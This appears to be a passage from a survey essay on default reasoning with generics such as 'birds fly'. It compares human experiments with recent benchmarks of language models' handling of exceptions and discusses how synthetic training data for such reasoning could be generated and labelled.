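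The pilot study also included both Nixon diamonds. Participants agreed with the experts that Republican Quakers are politically active. But when asked whether Republican Quakers are hawks or pacifists, half of the participants gave a definite answer, split evenly between the two. The experts' answer, that nobody can tell, was not the most common one.

Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter tested rules instead of benchmark answers. Their four experiments in *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning* (2005) covered three rules of System P: And, Or and Left Logical Equivalence. They compared people's conclusions with the highest and lowest probabilities that the premises allow. For example, if 90% of birds fly and 80% sing, between 70% and 80% do both. An answer above 80% is a conjunction fallacy, because the birds that do both can't outnumber the birds that sing.

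Pfeifer and Kleiter found that people's estimates agreed fairly well with these limits. There were few conjunction fallacies, which earlier psychologists had found to be common, but people more often went below the lower limit. *Experiments on nonmonotonic reasoning. The coherence of human probability judgments* adds that people's lower estimates were higher on average when the premises gave ranges instead of single percentages.

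*Human reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2007) describes another set of three experiments, which compared the step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" with the step from "if A, then B" and "not A" to "not B". Suppose that a bird has a 0.9 probability of flying, and that an animal has a 0.5 probability of being a bird. The probability that the animal flies is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and it rises to at most 0.95 if everything that isn't a bird flies. The probability that it doesn't fly is therefore between 0.05 and 0.55. People's answers agreed much better with the limits for the first step than for the second.

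These results support the view that people respect the limits that probability sets, but people can do that without drawing the conclusions of System P. With premises at 0.9, for example, someone can still reject "Tweety flies and sings" as too uncertain. Also, when the limits are as far apart as 0.45 and 0.95, half of all possible answers fall between them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, most studies support the rules of System P as a description of human reasoning, but results are mixed for cautious monotonicity and rational monotonicity. Findings conflict even on specificity, the principle behind the answer about penguins. Gerhard Schurz found that specificity played a role in people's reasoning, while Marilyn Ford and David Billington found that it didn't.

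### Experts or ordinary reasoners

An expert might say that people's mistakes in default reasoning are no reason to change its rules, just as mistakes in arithmetic are no reason to change arithmetic. The experiments give this view some support. People's answers changed when a story mentioned irrelevant class sizes, and those who took a definite view of Republican Quakers split evenly on premises that favoured neither side. A standard based on what most people say would also have to specify which people, which story and how large a majority, and it is hard to see why a conclusion should be correct because 53% of people draw it.

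But arithmetic has proofs, and experts on default reasoning have nothing comparable. They can prove that a system's rules have certain properties, but they often disagree about whether a reasoner should have those properties. Elio and Pelletier argue that default reasoning differs from deduction in this respect, because the conclusions people draw define what an artificial reasoner is supposed to achieve. On this view, if people consistently treat a similar journal as another exception, a theory that forbids doing so is a bad theory of default reasoning.

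This argument relies on people being good at default reasoning. Ford (2005) notes that psychologists seem to agree that people cope well with it. But people do so in a world they know a lot about, where mistakes have consequences. The experiments used stories about invented journals and drills, so they could measure whether people agreed with experts, but not whether their conclusions were true. A majority answer is good evidence of how people understand such a story, but weaker evidence of how to reason reliably.

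People who disagree may also be answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen's distinction between reasoning to an interpretation, which includes deciding what the premises mean and what counts as a valid conclusion, and reasoning from that interpretation. It also cites an experiment by Ruth Byrne in which people learned that if a woman meets her friend she will go to a play, that if she has enough money she will go to a play, and that she meets her friend. Many refused to conclude that she will go. This is an error in classical logic, but it is a reasonable answer if the sentence about her friend is a default and the one about money is a hint that she may not be able to afford a ticket.

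Elio and Pelletier used "normally", "usually" and "most" in the stories for their experiments, and they say it is unclear whether the word "normally" made any difference to people's answers. So we can't tell from these experiments either whether people whose answers differed from the experts' were following defaults badly or estimating proportions well.

Wheeler, in *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, rejects the idea that logic supplies the norms of reasoning as such, and asks instead how to apply a logic to a given problem. This approach is more promising than having either experts or the public decide which conclusions are correct. Experts can work out exactly what each system implies, and experiments can show what people understand by a sentence, but we can't learn from either what purpose a conclusion is meant to serve.

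### Choosing a standard by its purpose

If the purpose is to be right as often as possible, Mary's case is easy to decide once we know what share of the population are adults. If 75% are, we should guess that she isn't an adult, and if 90% are, that she is. Without that information, the correct answer is that the premises don't settle the question. Always arguing backwards will work well in some populations and badly in others.

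Being right as often as possible is different from rarely being wrong. A reasoner who always answers "can't tell" is never wrong, so the purpose must also say how much an answer is worth. Suppose a correct answer gains g, a wrong one costs c, and no answer gains or costs nothing. It is worth answering when the probability of being right is above

c / (c + g)

When adults are 75% of the population, "Mary isn't an adult" has a probability of 0.625. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, a conclusion is worth drawing when its probability is above one half, so this one is. If an error loses twice as many, the threshold rises to two thirds, and saying nothing is better.

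According to the encyclopedia, John Horty similarly thinks that floating conclusions are acceptable when conclusions are valuable and mistakes do little harm, but that a reasoner should avoid them as mistakes become more harmful. For example, a campaigner deciding whether to post Nixon a leaflet can assume that he is politically active, but a biographer should check before stating it as fact.

For other purposes, the speaker's intention matters more than the frequencies. A librarian who tells a new assistant that medical journals are usually in the Health Sciences library wants the assistant to look there first, and "can't tell" would be an unhelpful answer to a request for *Drug Developments*. If the same librarian says that adults have driving licences, the assistant is probably not meant to identify children by their lack of one. In both cases the assistant has to work out how the librarian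 meant the generalisation to be used, and can't do so from the form of the sentence.

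## Whether language models tell "birds fly" from "all birds fly"

People learn to use sentences like "birds fly" without studying any of the logics described so far. A language model, a program trained to predict text, might learn the same way.

There are good reasons to expect language models to tell "birds fly" from "all birds fly". Generics are common in text, and so are their exceptions, such as penguins. A program that predicts how a story about a penguin continues will do better if it doesn't expect the penguin to fly. The skill also doesn't seem to need formal teaching, since young children pick it up from little explicit evidence, as *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out.

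There are also reasons to doubt that language models learn the difference. Whether a writer starts from "birds fly" or "all birds fly", the next sentence about an ordinary bird will probably have it flying, so learning to predict text does little to teach a model to distinguish the two. The difference matters only when an exception turns up or when someone asks whether the conclusion is certain, which people rarely do. Some text even blurs the difference. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, note that datasets about reasoning often include generics unintentionally. If the premise is "cats purr" and the recorded answer is that Tom the cat must purr, a model trained on the example learns to ignore exceptions. Ordinary speakers do something similar when they accept "all ducks lay eggs".

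A model can go wrong in three ways. It can misread the sentence, treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly". It can read the sentence correctly but apply the wrong standard of inference, for example by rejecting "Tweety flies" as uncertain when the question was whether it is a reasonable conclusion. Or it can get both right but fail to revise its answer when told that Tweety is a penguin. A wrong answer can have any of these causes, so it matters what each experiment holds fixed.

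### What models take a generic to mean

One way to test the reading is to change the sentence and keep the question the same. *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, published in January 2026, does this by repeating an experiment that Susan Gelman and colleagues ran on children and adults in 2002. The experimenter says that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have an unfamiliar property, then asks whether a particular bear has it. People aged four and over extend the property most readily after "all bears" and least readily after "some bears", with "bears" in between.

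The 2026 version started with ten vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Only two, both from the Qwen3-VL family, passed the preliminary checks on recognising objects and understanding "all" and "some". Several of the others were told that there were 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them were red, but often answered that not all the blocks were red.

The two remaining models gave the same ordering as people, with or without pictures. They were less likely to extend a generic about objects than one about animals. The researchers also looked at the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a sentence. In the middle stages of processing, the states for "every bear is daxable" and "all bears are daxable" were close to each other, as were those for "a bear is daxable" and "bears are daxable". The states were grouped by meaning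 rather than wording, though the researchers didn't show that this grouping causes the models' answers.

So at least two small models don't treat "bears" as equivalent to "all bears". But the experiment measured only how the probability of answering "yes" changed with the sentence. A model could produce the right ordering and still be far too confident about what follows from the generic.

In October 2026, Abassy and colleagues tested the reading differently, by asking twelve models which generics they accept. They compared the answers with a rule that Ryu, Yang and Park had fitted to people's judgements in 2022. The rule uses prevalence and cue validity, which is how strongly a property points to the kind. For "ducks lay eggs", cue validity is how likely an egg-laying bird is to be a duck. With P for prevalence from 0 to 100 and C for cue validity from −3 to 3, the predicted acceptability,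 also from −3 to 3, is

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Suppose only 10% of a kind have some property. The predicted rating is about 1.2 if C is 2.5, so people should accept the generic, but about −2.5 if C is −1, so they should reject it. At a prevalence of 90%, the same values of C give ratings of 2.4 and 1.5. Cue validity therefore matters most for rare properties, which is why people accept the generic about mosquitoes and the West Nile virus.

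Both factors affected the models' responses, and they mostly interacted in the same direction as in people, though less clearly. Across twelve models and four analyses, 43 of the 48 estimates of the interaction had the same sign as the human one, but only 14 of those 43 were statistically significant. Cue validity would not affect the responses of a model that read every generic as "all". Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, whereas a model that read every generic as "most" would accept it.

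Abassy and colleagues also found two differences from the theories of human judgement. The models recognised which properties were dangerous or striking but were no more willing to accept generics about them, contrary to Leslie's account. The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was whether it judged the sentence factually accurate. This does not explain how the model decides that a sentence with exceptions is accurate, and prevalence and the other factors explained a substantial part of those judgements too.

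When six smaller models had to explain themselves before rating a sentence, the explanations that ended in rejection were much more likely to contain "all", "implies all" and "generalization". This suggests that the models sometimes misread a generic as a claim about every member and rejected it because it had exceptions.

### Reasonable or certain

In a study that appeared in August 2025, Kirkpatrick and Sterken focused on the standard of inference. They wrote 20 examples of each pattern, such as the one about Mary's driving licence, and asked 28 models whether the conclusion could be "defeasibly" inferred, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

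The best scores on the 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken considered uncontroversial were about 96%. The table shows some of the results, with the change in percentage points when a model was given worked examples or had to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Change with worked examples | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −6.8 | −7.6 |
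| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (0613 version) | 93.5% | +2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7% | +2.3 | −11.8 |
| Phi-2 | 80.1% | +3.5 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +16.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1% | −1.0 | −41.5 |
| Code Llama 7B | 19.9% | +0.8 | +38.0 |

The top scores don't seem to come from remembering facts about birds. Each pattern also had 20 versions with invented words, such as "zarpies live in the ocean", and the models' answers to these had an average correlation of 0.95 with their answers to the ordinary versions.

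The scores in the middle of the table are less impressive, because the correct answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns. A model that always answers "yes" gets about 80%, and one that always answers "no" gets about 20%. Phi-2 and Code Llama 7B scored almost exactly that. A score of 80% on this test is therefore no evidence of default reasoning, though 96% is, because a model can't reach it without answering "no" to most of the patterns where that is correct. Kirkpatrick and Sterken put the score for guessing at 50%, which assumes that the guesser tosses a coin.

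The answer key also favours some theories over others, since it includes patterns on which formal systems disagree, such as those about Mary and about Fido, the three-legged dog. A model that declined to conclude that Fido is hairy would lose marks, even though rational closure does not draw that conclusion either. All 28 models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Models placed higher in a popular public ranking tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), which suggests that later models would do better.

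In a more revealing part of the study, Kirkpatrick and Sterken compared three versions of the same question for eight patterns. The model had to say whether a conclusion was a reasonable default inference from a generic, whether it followed deductively from the generic, and whether it followed deductively after they had added "all" to the premise. The right answers for the first four patterns below are "yes", "no" and "yes".

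| Pattern | Reasonable from the generic | Deductive from the generic | Deductive from "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 80.5% correct | 25.1% correct | 74.8% correct |
| The same, with the added fact that Tweety is a sparrow | 75.8% | 31.2% | 67.7% |
| The same, with the added rule that whales swim | 73.0% | 30.1% | 65.4% |
| Mary has no driving licence, so she isn't an adult | 80.3% | 34.5% | 69.3% |
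| Block A is off the table, but block B is on it | 59.2% | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The figures are averages over the 28 models. In the simplest pattern, models usually accepted that Tweety flies as a reasonable conclusion, but about three quarters of the time they also said that it followed deductively. A model has to answer both questions correctly to show that it can tell the two standards apart. Given accuracies of 80.5% and 25.1% on the two questions, both answers were correct in at least about 6% of pairs (80.5 + 25.1 − 100) and at most 25%.

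Models that did better on the first question tended to do worse on the second. The correlation was −0.68 for the simplest pattern and negative for seven of the eight patterns. We would expect this if many models had a general tendency to say "yes" and differed mainly in how strong it was. But the averages mix strong and weak models, so they don't show whether the few best ones could tell the standards apart.

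Contradictory premises explain the low figure for the blocks in the last column. All heavy blocks are supposed to be on the table, but A is a heavy block that isn't. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so "yes" is technically correct, but a model that refuses to conclude anything is behaving like most people.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken offer two explanations for the main result. Either the models don't distinguish a reasonable inference from a deductive one, or they read "birds fly" as "all birds fly", which would make the conclusion follow deductively. The three versions can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because both predict "yes" for all three.

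The wording also affected the answers. For the pattern about blocks, replacing "infer" with "conclude" after "defeasibly" made almost no difference. But when the researchers put all the premises into a single "if" clause and asked whether it was reasonable to reach the conclusion, the models' results no longer correlated with those for the original wording. "Defeasibly" is a technical word, so the test may partly measure whether a model knows it. The order of two premises also mattered. On one pattern, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% when the more specific premise came first.

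### When reasoning step by step made things worse

Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their scores, although it usually helps with arithmetic and logic puzzles. Of the 18 models that scored above 75% with direct answers, 14 did worse when they had to explain first, and the average score for the 18 fell by 11 points.

The written explanations give a clue to the kind of mistake a model made, which a bare "yes" or "no" can't. In one, GPT-4 misread "snerfs are happy" as implying that all snerfs are happy. Gemini 1.5 Flash made a different mistake in a problem about hummingbirds. The premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird that doesn't, and that Henry is another hummingbird. The model wrote that Henry is likely to drink nectar, added that the inference could turn out to be false, and answered "no". It had read the generic correctly, but it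 rejected the inference because it might be wrong, even though this kind of inference is supposed to allow for error.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models may be overthinking, as people sometimes do when they have to put a judgement into words, or that their explanations reveal a gap in understanding that doesn't show in quick answers. Alternatively, step-by-step prompts may lead a model to apply the standards of textbook logic, where a counterexample makes an argument bad. The effect varied so much between models that it probably has more than one cause. It is also weak evidence about newer systems trained to reason at length before answering.

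### Changing an answer when the evidence changes

The questions in that study presented all their premises at once, so no model had to retract a conclusion when given new information. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) had earlier found that models behaved somewhat like people when given exceptions to a generic, but that irrelevant and even supporting examples also often changed their judgements.

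Allaway and McKeown studied these reactions with about 95,000 questions based on about 8,000 generics. In a typical question, the premises are that cats sleep in trees and that a wumox is a cat, and the conclusion is that wumoxes presumably sleep in trees. The model then gets one more piece of information and has to classify it as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

| Added information | Recorded answer |
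|---|---|
| Leopards are cats, and leopards sleep in trees | Strengthens |
| Koalas are not cats, and koalas sleep in trees | Strengthens |
| Cheetahs are cats, and cheetahs do not sleep in trees | Weakens |
| Dogs are not cats, and dogs do not sleep in trees | No effect |
| Cats sleep in beds | No effect |

None of the 12 models did well on all five types. The best overall F1 score was about 0.64, where 1 is perfect and both wrong and missed labels lower the score. Models were generally better at recognising information that strengthened a conclusion than information that weakened it. They had trouble with irrelevant information and with support from other kinds of animal, like the koalas. When models did poorly, it was often because they relied on knowledge of the world instead of the premises.

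Some of the recorded answers are debatable. If koalas sleeping in trees is evidence that wumoxes do, it is odd that the habits of dogs count for nothing. The labels for such cases draw partly on psychological findings that varied evidence makes a generalisation more convincing, but a reader could accept those findings and still think dogs are a little relevant. The label for "cats sleep in beds" is doubtful too. Just as "elephants live in Asia" makes people less sure that a given elephant lives in Africa, learning that cats sleep in beds could make someone less sure about sleeping in trees. The labels for leopards and cheetahs are much harder to dispute, and a model's mistakes on those would be more worrying.

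In the problems in the table, the new information may make someone less confident that wumoxes sleep in trees, but they can still think that wumoxes probably do. In some other problems the wumox is a cheetah, so learning that cheetahs do not sleep in trees defeats the conclusion, but the model still only has to say whether the information strengthens the conclusion, weakens it or has no effect. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models give up a conclusion when they should, using generated conversations that introduce facts one at a time. After each new fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the main question. In the problems about defaults, it also says whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference.

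Suppose the model is told that tools are generally made of titanium, that things made of titanium are generally shiny, and that a kitylu is a tool. It should conclude that the kitylu is shiny. If it is then told that this kitylu is an exception to the rule about tools, it should withdraw that conclusion. Because the names are invented, the model can't have memorised the answer. The word "generally" also helps by making it clear that the rules have exceptions.

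The test set had 900 conversations and more than 18,000 questions. GPT-5.1 got 64% of the main questions right in the easier default problems and 55% in the harder ones. Problems about which classes inherit a property were easier, and GPT-5.1 scored above 90% on the simple ones.

Most models were much more accurate when a new fact supported their current answer than when it defeated it. In default problems, when GPT-5.1 had said "yes" and the next fact defeated the conclusion, it gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. Its accuracy after a supporting fact was more than 90 percentage points higher. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to resist evidence against existing beliefs. They didn't test people on the same conversations, so we don't know how the models compare with people.

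After a fact that should have overturned its answer, GPT-5-mini correctly classified the fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but corrected its main answer only 20% of the time. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 85% and 15%. Both models apparently identified the direction of the evidence but usually didn't revise their answers to match.

This finding needs care for two reasons. First, "weakened" and "yes" are compatible answers in ordinary English, because evidence can weaken a conclusion without defeating it. The models were wrong only because the new fact blocked the rule they needed. Second, the correct answer is debatable. Sadhu and colleagues reserve "unknown" for evenly balanced conflicts, so when a chain of rules breaks in the middle, the correct answer appears to be "no". In default logic, an exception to the rule about tools would leave open whether the kitylu is shiny,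 so a model that moved from "yes" to "unknown" would be reasoning well but would still be marked wrong. However, Sadhu and colleagues report that the models kept answering "yes", which is wrong on any reading of the premises.

The other reason is that the models' ability to recognise weakening evidence depended on the order of the questions. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at this fell from 97% to 26% when the question about the effect of the new fact came before the main question, and three other models showed similar drops. This makes it hard to maintain that the models know the evidence is unfavourable.

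Reasoning at length greatly helped Qwen3-32B, which can also answer directly. With direct answers, it was 67 points more accurate after supporting facts than after defeating ones, but reasoning reduced the gap to about one point. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found the opposite for most of the older models. The tasks differ, though, since keeping careful track matters more with a growing list of rules than with a single short inference. Reasoning doesn't always close the gap, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and its gap was as large as Qwen3-32B's without reasoning.

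Some models had the opposite problem and revised their answers too readily. In the easier problems with a branching tree of classes, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of irrelevant facts. GPT-5.1 did so less than 1% of the time. A model that ignores irrelevant facts is not necessarily good at responding to relevant ones, and an average accuracy score does not separate the two abilities.

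### Writing the rule for exceptions

In all these experiments, someone other than the model decides what the exceptions are. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) has the model define them instead. He gives it several small worlds, each with about ten objects, and a default that some of the objects violate. The model has to write one formula that specifies which objects are abnormal, so that the default holds for all the others in every world. In the bird example, the input would be lists of birds, some of which don't fly, and the formula might define a bird as abnormal if it is a penguin.

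The problems use only logical notation with meaningless predicates, so the model has no generic sentence to misread. The worlds are small enough for a program to check each formula exactly. Declaring every object abnormal would always work, so Batzoglou also compares the number of exceptions with the smallest number possible, in the spirit of circumscription. Batzoglou then tests each formula on five worlds the model hasn't seen.

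| Model | Formula works in all the worlds shown | Formula works in all the new worlds | Average length of formula, in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 6.9 |

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Most recent ones can repair a default for the worlds they are given, with only one or two more exceptions per world than necessary. Many of these repairs fail in new worlds, and GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of why. It marked the fewest objects as abnormal, but it used very long formulas fitted to the given worlds, and most of these failed in new ones.

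The worlds shown may be compatible with several sensible rules, so a failure in a new world isn't a mistake in logic. The new worlds were no harder than the original ones, because Batzoglou had chosen only the original ones to rule out simple but wrong formulas.

Some of the problems leave facts out. In one version, the formula has to work for at least one way of filling the gaps, and in another it has to work for every way. The second version is like sceptical reasoning, and its formulas were especially likely to stop working in new worlds. In the other versions, the more common problem was that a formula still worked but marked too many objects as exceptions.

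### Telling the three failures apart

A single answer can have several possible causes, so a test needs a set of matched questions. The following four would distinguish between the possible failures of a model given "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird".

| Question | Good answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Could there be a bird that doesn't fly? | Yes | Misreading the sentence |
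| Is it reasonable to expect Tweety to fly? | Yes | Demanding certainty |
| Is it certain that Tweety flies? | No | Misreading, or treating a default as a proof |
| Tweety is a penguin, and penguins don't fly. Is it still reasonable to expect Tweety to fly? | No | Failing to revise |

The first question distinguishes between the two explanations that Kirkpatrick and Sterken left open. If a model answers that some birds might not fly but that Tweety certainly does, it hasn't misread the generic, so its mistake must be in the standard it applies. The test would need invented words, because a model can answer the first question about real birds from memory. The third question should also be asked with "all birds fly", where the right answer is "yes", to catch models that deny certainty in every case.

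Existing tests cover parts of this list. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* detects misreading well because only the quantifier changes, but it doesn't test the difference between a reasonable conclusion and a certain one. Kirkpatrick and Sterken test that difference, but can rule out misreading only through the written explanations. Sadhu and colleagues come closest to isolating a failure to revise, since "generally" signals exceptions and the second question shows whether the model identified which way the evidence points. Allaway and McKeown's questions also show whether a model identifies the direction of the evidence, but not whether it would ever give up the conclusion. Batzoglou's test avoids misreading by not using English, so a good score on it is no evidence that a model interprets "birds fly" correctly.

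Recent models treat generics as weaker than "all" and accept them for roughly the reasons people do, so on this evidence misreading is probably not their main problem. Many models from 2023 and 2024 confused the standards, and none of the later studies repeats that comparison. The best-documented weakness in newer models is failure to revise, but it depends heavily on the model, the order of the questions and whether the model reasons first. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

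The six studies hardly use "most" or "usually" either. Abassy and colleagues put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each generic and recorded which version made the rest of the sentence most probable for the smaller models. "All" fitted the most widespread properties best and "some" the rarest, so the models connect these words with roughly the right proportions. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* mentions a 2025 study by Wong and colleagues on vague quantifiers such as "few" and "many". But none of the six studies gives a model the premise "most birds fly" and asks what follows about Tweety. The omission is surprising because "most" has an agreed definition. Everyone agrees that "most birds fly" allows for flightless birds and that Tweety might be one, so a wrong answer could not be blamed on a disputed theory of generics.

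## How training examples could be generated and labelled

A program could generate millions of such questions with their answers, for training as well as testing. This already works for deduction. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called Formal Logic Deduction (FLD) that generates deduction problems with their proofs and correct labels.

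### The method that works for deduction

FLD begins with the proof and arrives at the question last:

1. It joins inference rules at random into a proof tree, with the premises at the leaves and the conclusion at the root.
2. It adds distractors, which are premises that the proof doesn't need but that look like the ones it does. If the proof uses "if A and B, then C", a distractor might be "if A and C, then B".
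3. It puts each formula into English by choosing a template, such as "If A, then B" or "A leads to B", and filling it with random content. A might become "an earthquake occurs" and B "the year ends".
4. It chooses a hypothesis. The root of the tree gets the label "proved", and its negation gets "disproved". For "unknown", the program removes some of the premises that the proof needs.

The inference rules are the axioms of first-order logic. Every valid first-order inference is a chain of such steps, by Gödel's completeness theorem, and no such chain produces an invalid inference. Adding distractors can't invalidate a proof, because deduction is monotonic. The content of the sentences can be random, because validity depends only on their form, and random content stops a model from using background knowledge to answer.

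*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger version of the corpus, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, about 50 inference rules, proofs of up to eight steps and up to 20 distractors per problem. Many distractors are near misses. For example, if the proof uses "if F, then H", the text may also contain "if F and G, then H" without stating G.

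They trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on 100,000 of these problems and tested them on 31 other benchmarks. The table shows average scores for the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Benchmarks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Coding | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Natural language inference | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| All 31 | 60.0 | 64.4 |

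The design of the corpus made a large difference. An older corpus with two inference rules and about 100 words raised the logic score by only 0.3 points. Morishita and colleagues also trained the smaller model on versions of their corpus with one feature removed. Its logic score was 52.2 with the full corpus, 49.9 without distractors and 50.4 with only two inference rules. Using a small vocabulary or a single wording for each formula did not change the logic score but slightly lowered the average across all benchmarks.

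Training on thousands of statements about invented facts can also displace a model's knowledge of real ones. When Morishita and colleagues left out a technique that keeps the model's parameters close to their original values, the trained models did worse than models without this training.

*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) generates problems in planning, first-order logic, grammar, equations and causal reasoning, and checks each answer with a solver. Mixing these problems into a model's original training text improved its reasoning without making it worse at modelling ordinary language.

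### Where the guarantees fail

Suppose the program has to write problems about tovs, an invented kind of animal, and one of the premises is "tovs hum".

The program now has no agreed set of rules for building proofs. It could use System P, which is complete for statements about what is normal, but it then couldn't conclude that green tovs hum. A model trained on those labels would learn that any irrelevant detail cancels a default. Rational closure, lexicographic closure and default logic all allow the conclusion, but they give different results in other cases.

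When generalisations have exceptions, adding distractors can change the answer. From "tovs hum" and "Kip is a tov", the program can construct a default argument that Kip hums. If it then adds that brins are tovs, that brins don't hum and that Kip is a brin, it can still construct that argument but should no longer accept the conclusion. The program therefore has to finish the text before it computes the label. FLD's method for producing "unknown" examples also fails, because deleting "Kip is a brin" may change the answer from "Kip doesn't hum" to "Kip hums", rather than to "unknown".

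Random content also removes the background knowledge that listeners use to interpret a generic. Two arguments of the same form can even support different conclusions because of their content, as the royal elephant and marine chaplain examples showed. Examples with invented words therefore need to include instructions for how to treat the generalisation.

### Labels from a solver

One way to label examples is to choose a formal system, say which one, and let a program compute what follows. *LogicNMR* (Xiu, Xiao and Liu, 2022) does this with Reiter's default logic. Its defaults include their exceptions, as in "If someone is dynamic then he is cute, unless he is petite". Each problem begins with up to twelve defaults and one or two facts about a named person. The program then adds five more facts, one at a time, each followed by a question. It translates the defaults into a logic program, and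 a standard solver determines whether the statement being asked about is true, false or neither.

Xiu and colleagues ensure that every problem has exactly one extension by not allowing any default's conclusion to contradict another default's assumptions. This restriction makes the labels unambiguous, but it removes much of what makes default reasoning hard. It rules out the Nixon diamond, as well as the pair "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" if each is a normal default. An exception such as being petite must be a stated fact and can't be inferred using another default. *MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) is a later benchmark for problems with several extensions.

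*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) keeps conflicts between rules and states which rule takes priority. In one problem, a frog has $81, a lion has $48 and a dog has $3. Rule 1 says that if the frog has more money than the lion and the dog together, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields. Rule 2 says that anyone who attacks those fields doesn't build one there. Rule 2 has priority, but nothing in the text implies that the frog attacks the fields, so the frog builds the power plant.

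The program works backwards from the question. It picks a rule that would give the answer, then adds an opposing rule with a set probability. If it adds one, it either gives the first rule priority, or gives the opposing rule priority but leaves out a fact that the opposing rule needs. To produce an "unknown" problem, it randomly changes the facts and rules, running a solver after each change, until neither answer follows. This avoids FLD's difficulty with deleted premises, because the solver checks the finished problem.

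The best argument for solver labels is that they are exact, easy to produce and available for problems of any size. *ArgGYM* (2026) also uses them. The labels are correct only relative to the chosen system, but that system can be specified in the question. BoardgameQA largely does this by stating which rules take priority, which a reader who has never heard of defeasible logic can follow.

Correct labels don't guarantee that a model learns the intended skill. After training on LogicNMR, three small language models scored at least 94% on new problems with the same number of added facts. But RoBERTa, the best of them, fell from 99.6% to 50.0% when trained on problems with one added fact and tested on problems with three. When trained on problems with five, it scored 57.5% on simpler problems with one. Kazemi and colleagues likewise found that models often predicted the correct label but gave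 a wrong proof. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the scores are dated. But models trained on a new corpus could also fail to learn the intended skill if all its problems have the same structure.

### Labels from probabilities

A default logic solver doesn't use the figure in "90% of tovs hum". In *RuleBert*, Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) did use such figures. They took 161 rules from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and each rule had a confidence score for how reliable it was. For example, the rule that two people with a child in common are married had a score of 0.7. They generated 3.2 million examples from these rules and used a probabilistic solver to calculate how likely each conclusion was.

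They then changed the training so that the model learned the probability rather than just "true" or "false". If the solver gives a conclusion a probability w, the error to be reduced is

w × (error if the label is "true") + (1 − w) × (error if the label is "false")

With the usual measure of error, a model does best on an example with a probability of 0.7 by predicting 0.7. For one rule with a confidence of 0.825, a model trained this way came within 0.1 of the solver's probability on 83% of test examples, compared with 34% for a model trained with ordinary labels.

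DBpedia provides a good argument for using probabilities. Researchers extracted 7,015 rules from it, and only 11% had a confidence above 95%. Turning the rest into defaults would discard their confidence values.

Labelling is harder when more than one rule applies, because the rules' separate probabilities don't determine a combined one, as Fred's risk of heart disease showed. The solver that Saeed and colleagues used still returns a single number. It weights each consistent set of beliefs according to which rules the set satisfies, then converts the weights into probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that other systems could replace it, and another system might return a different number for the same text. A safer label for such problems is the range of probabilities that the premises allow, even if that range is 0 to 1.

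A generator can avoid the problem by supplying all the probabilities that the answer depends on. The causal problems in *Reasoning Core* use random Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a full set of probabilities attached. These probabilities determine how likely any event is given another, so the solver needs no extra assumption. However, such problems no longer resemble everyday reasoning, in which people usually have only a few loose generalisations to work from.

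### Labels from people

A solver can use only the exceptions that someone has written down, whereas people recognise new ones at once. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues used this ability to build the δ-NLI dataset in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020). Each item has a premise, a conclusion that the premise leaves open, and an update. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), the premise is that some people are sitting around a rectangular table, and the conclusion is that they have a work meeting. The update that the people are toddlers makes the conclusion less likely.

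Paid volunteers were asked to write each update as either a strengthener or a weakener, and other people checked the results using a five-point scale. This method requires no theory of defaults and no rule that toddlers don't hold work meetings. It is the strongest of the three sources for real generalisations in ordinary English, because whether a fact about toddlers matters depends on the world and on how people understand a sentence.

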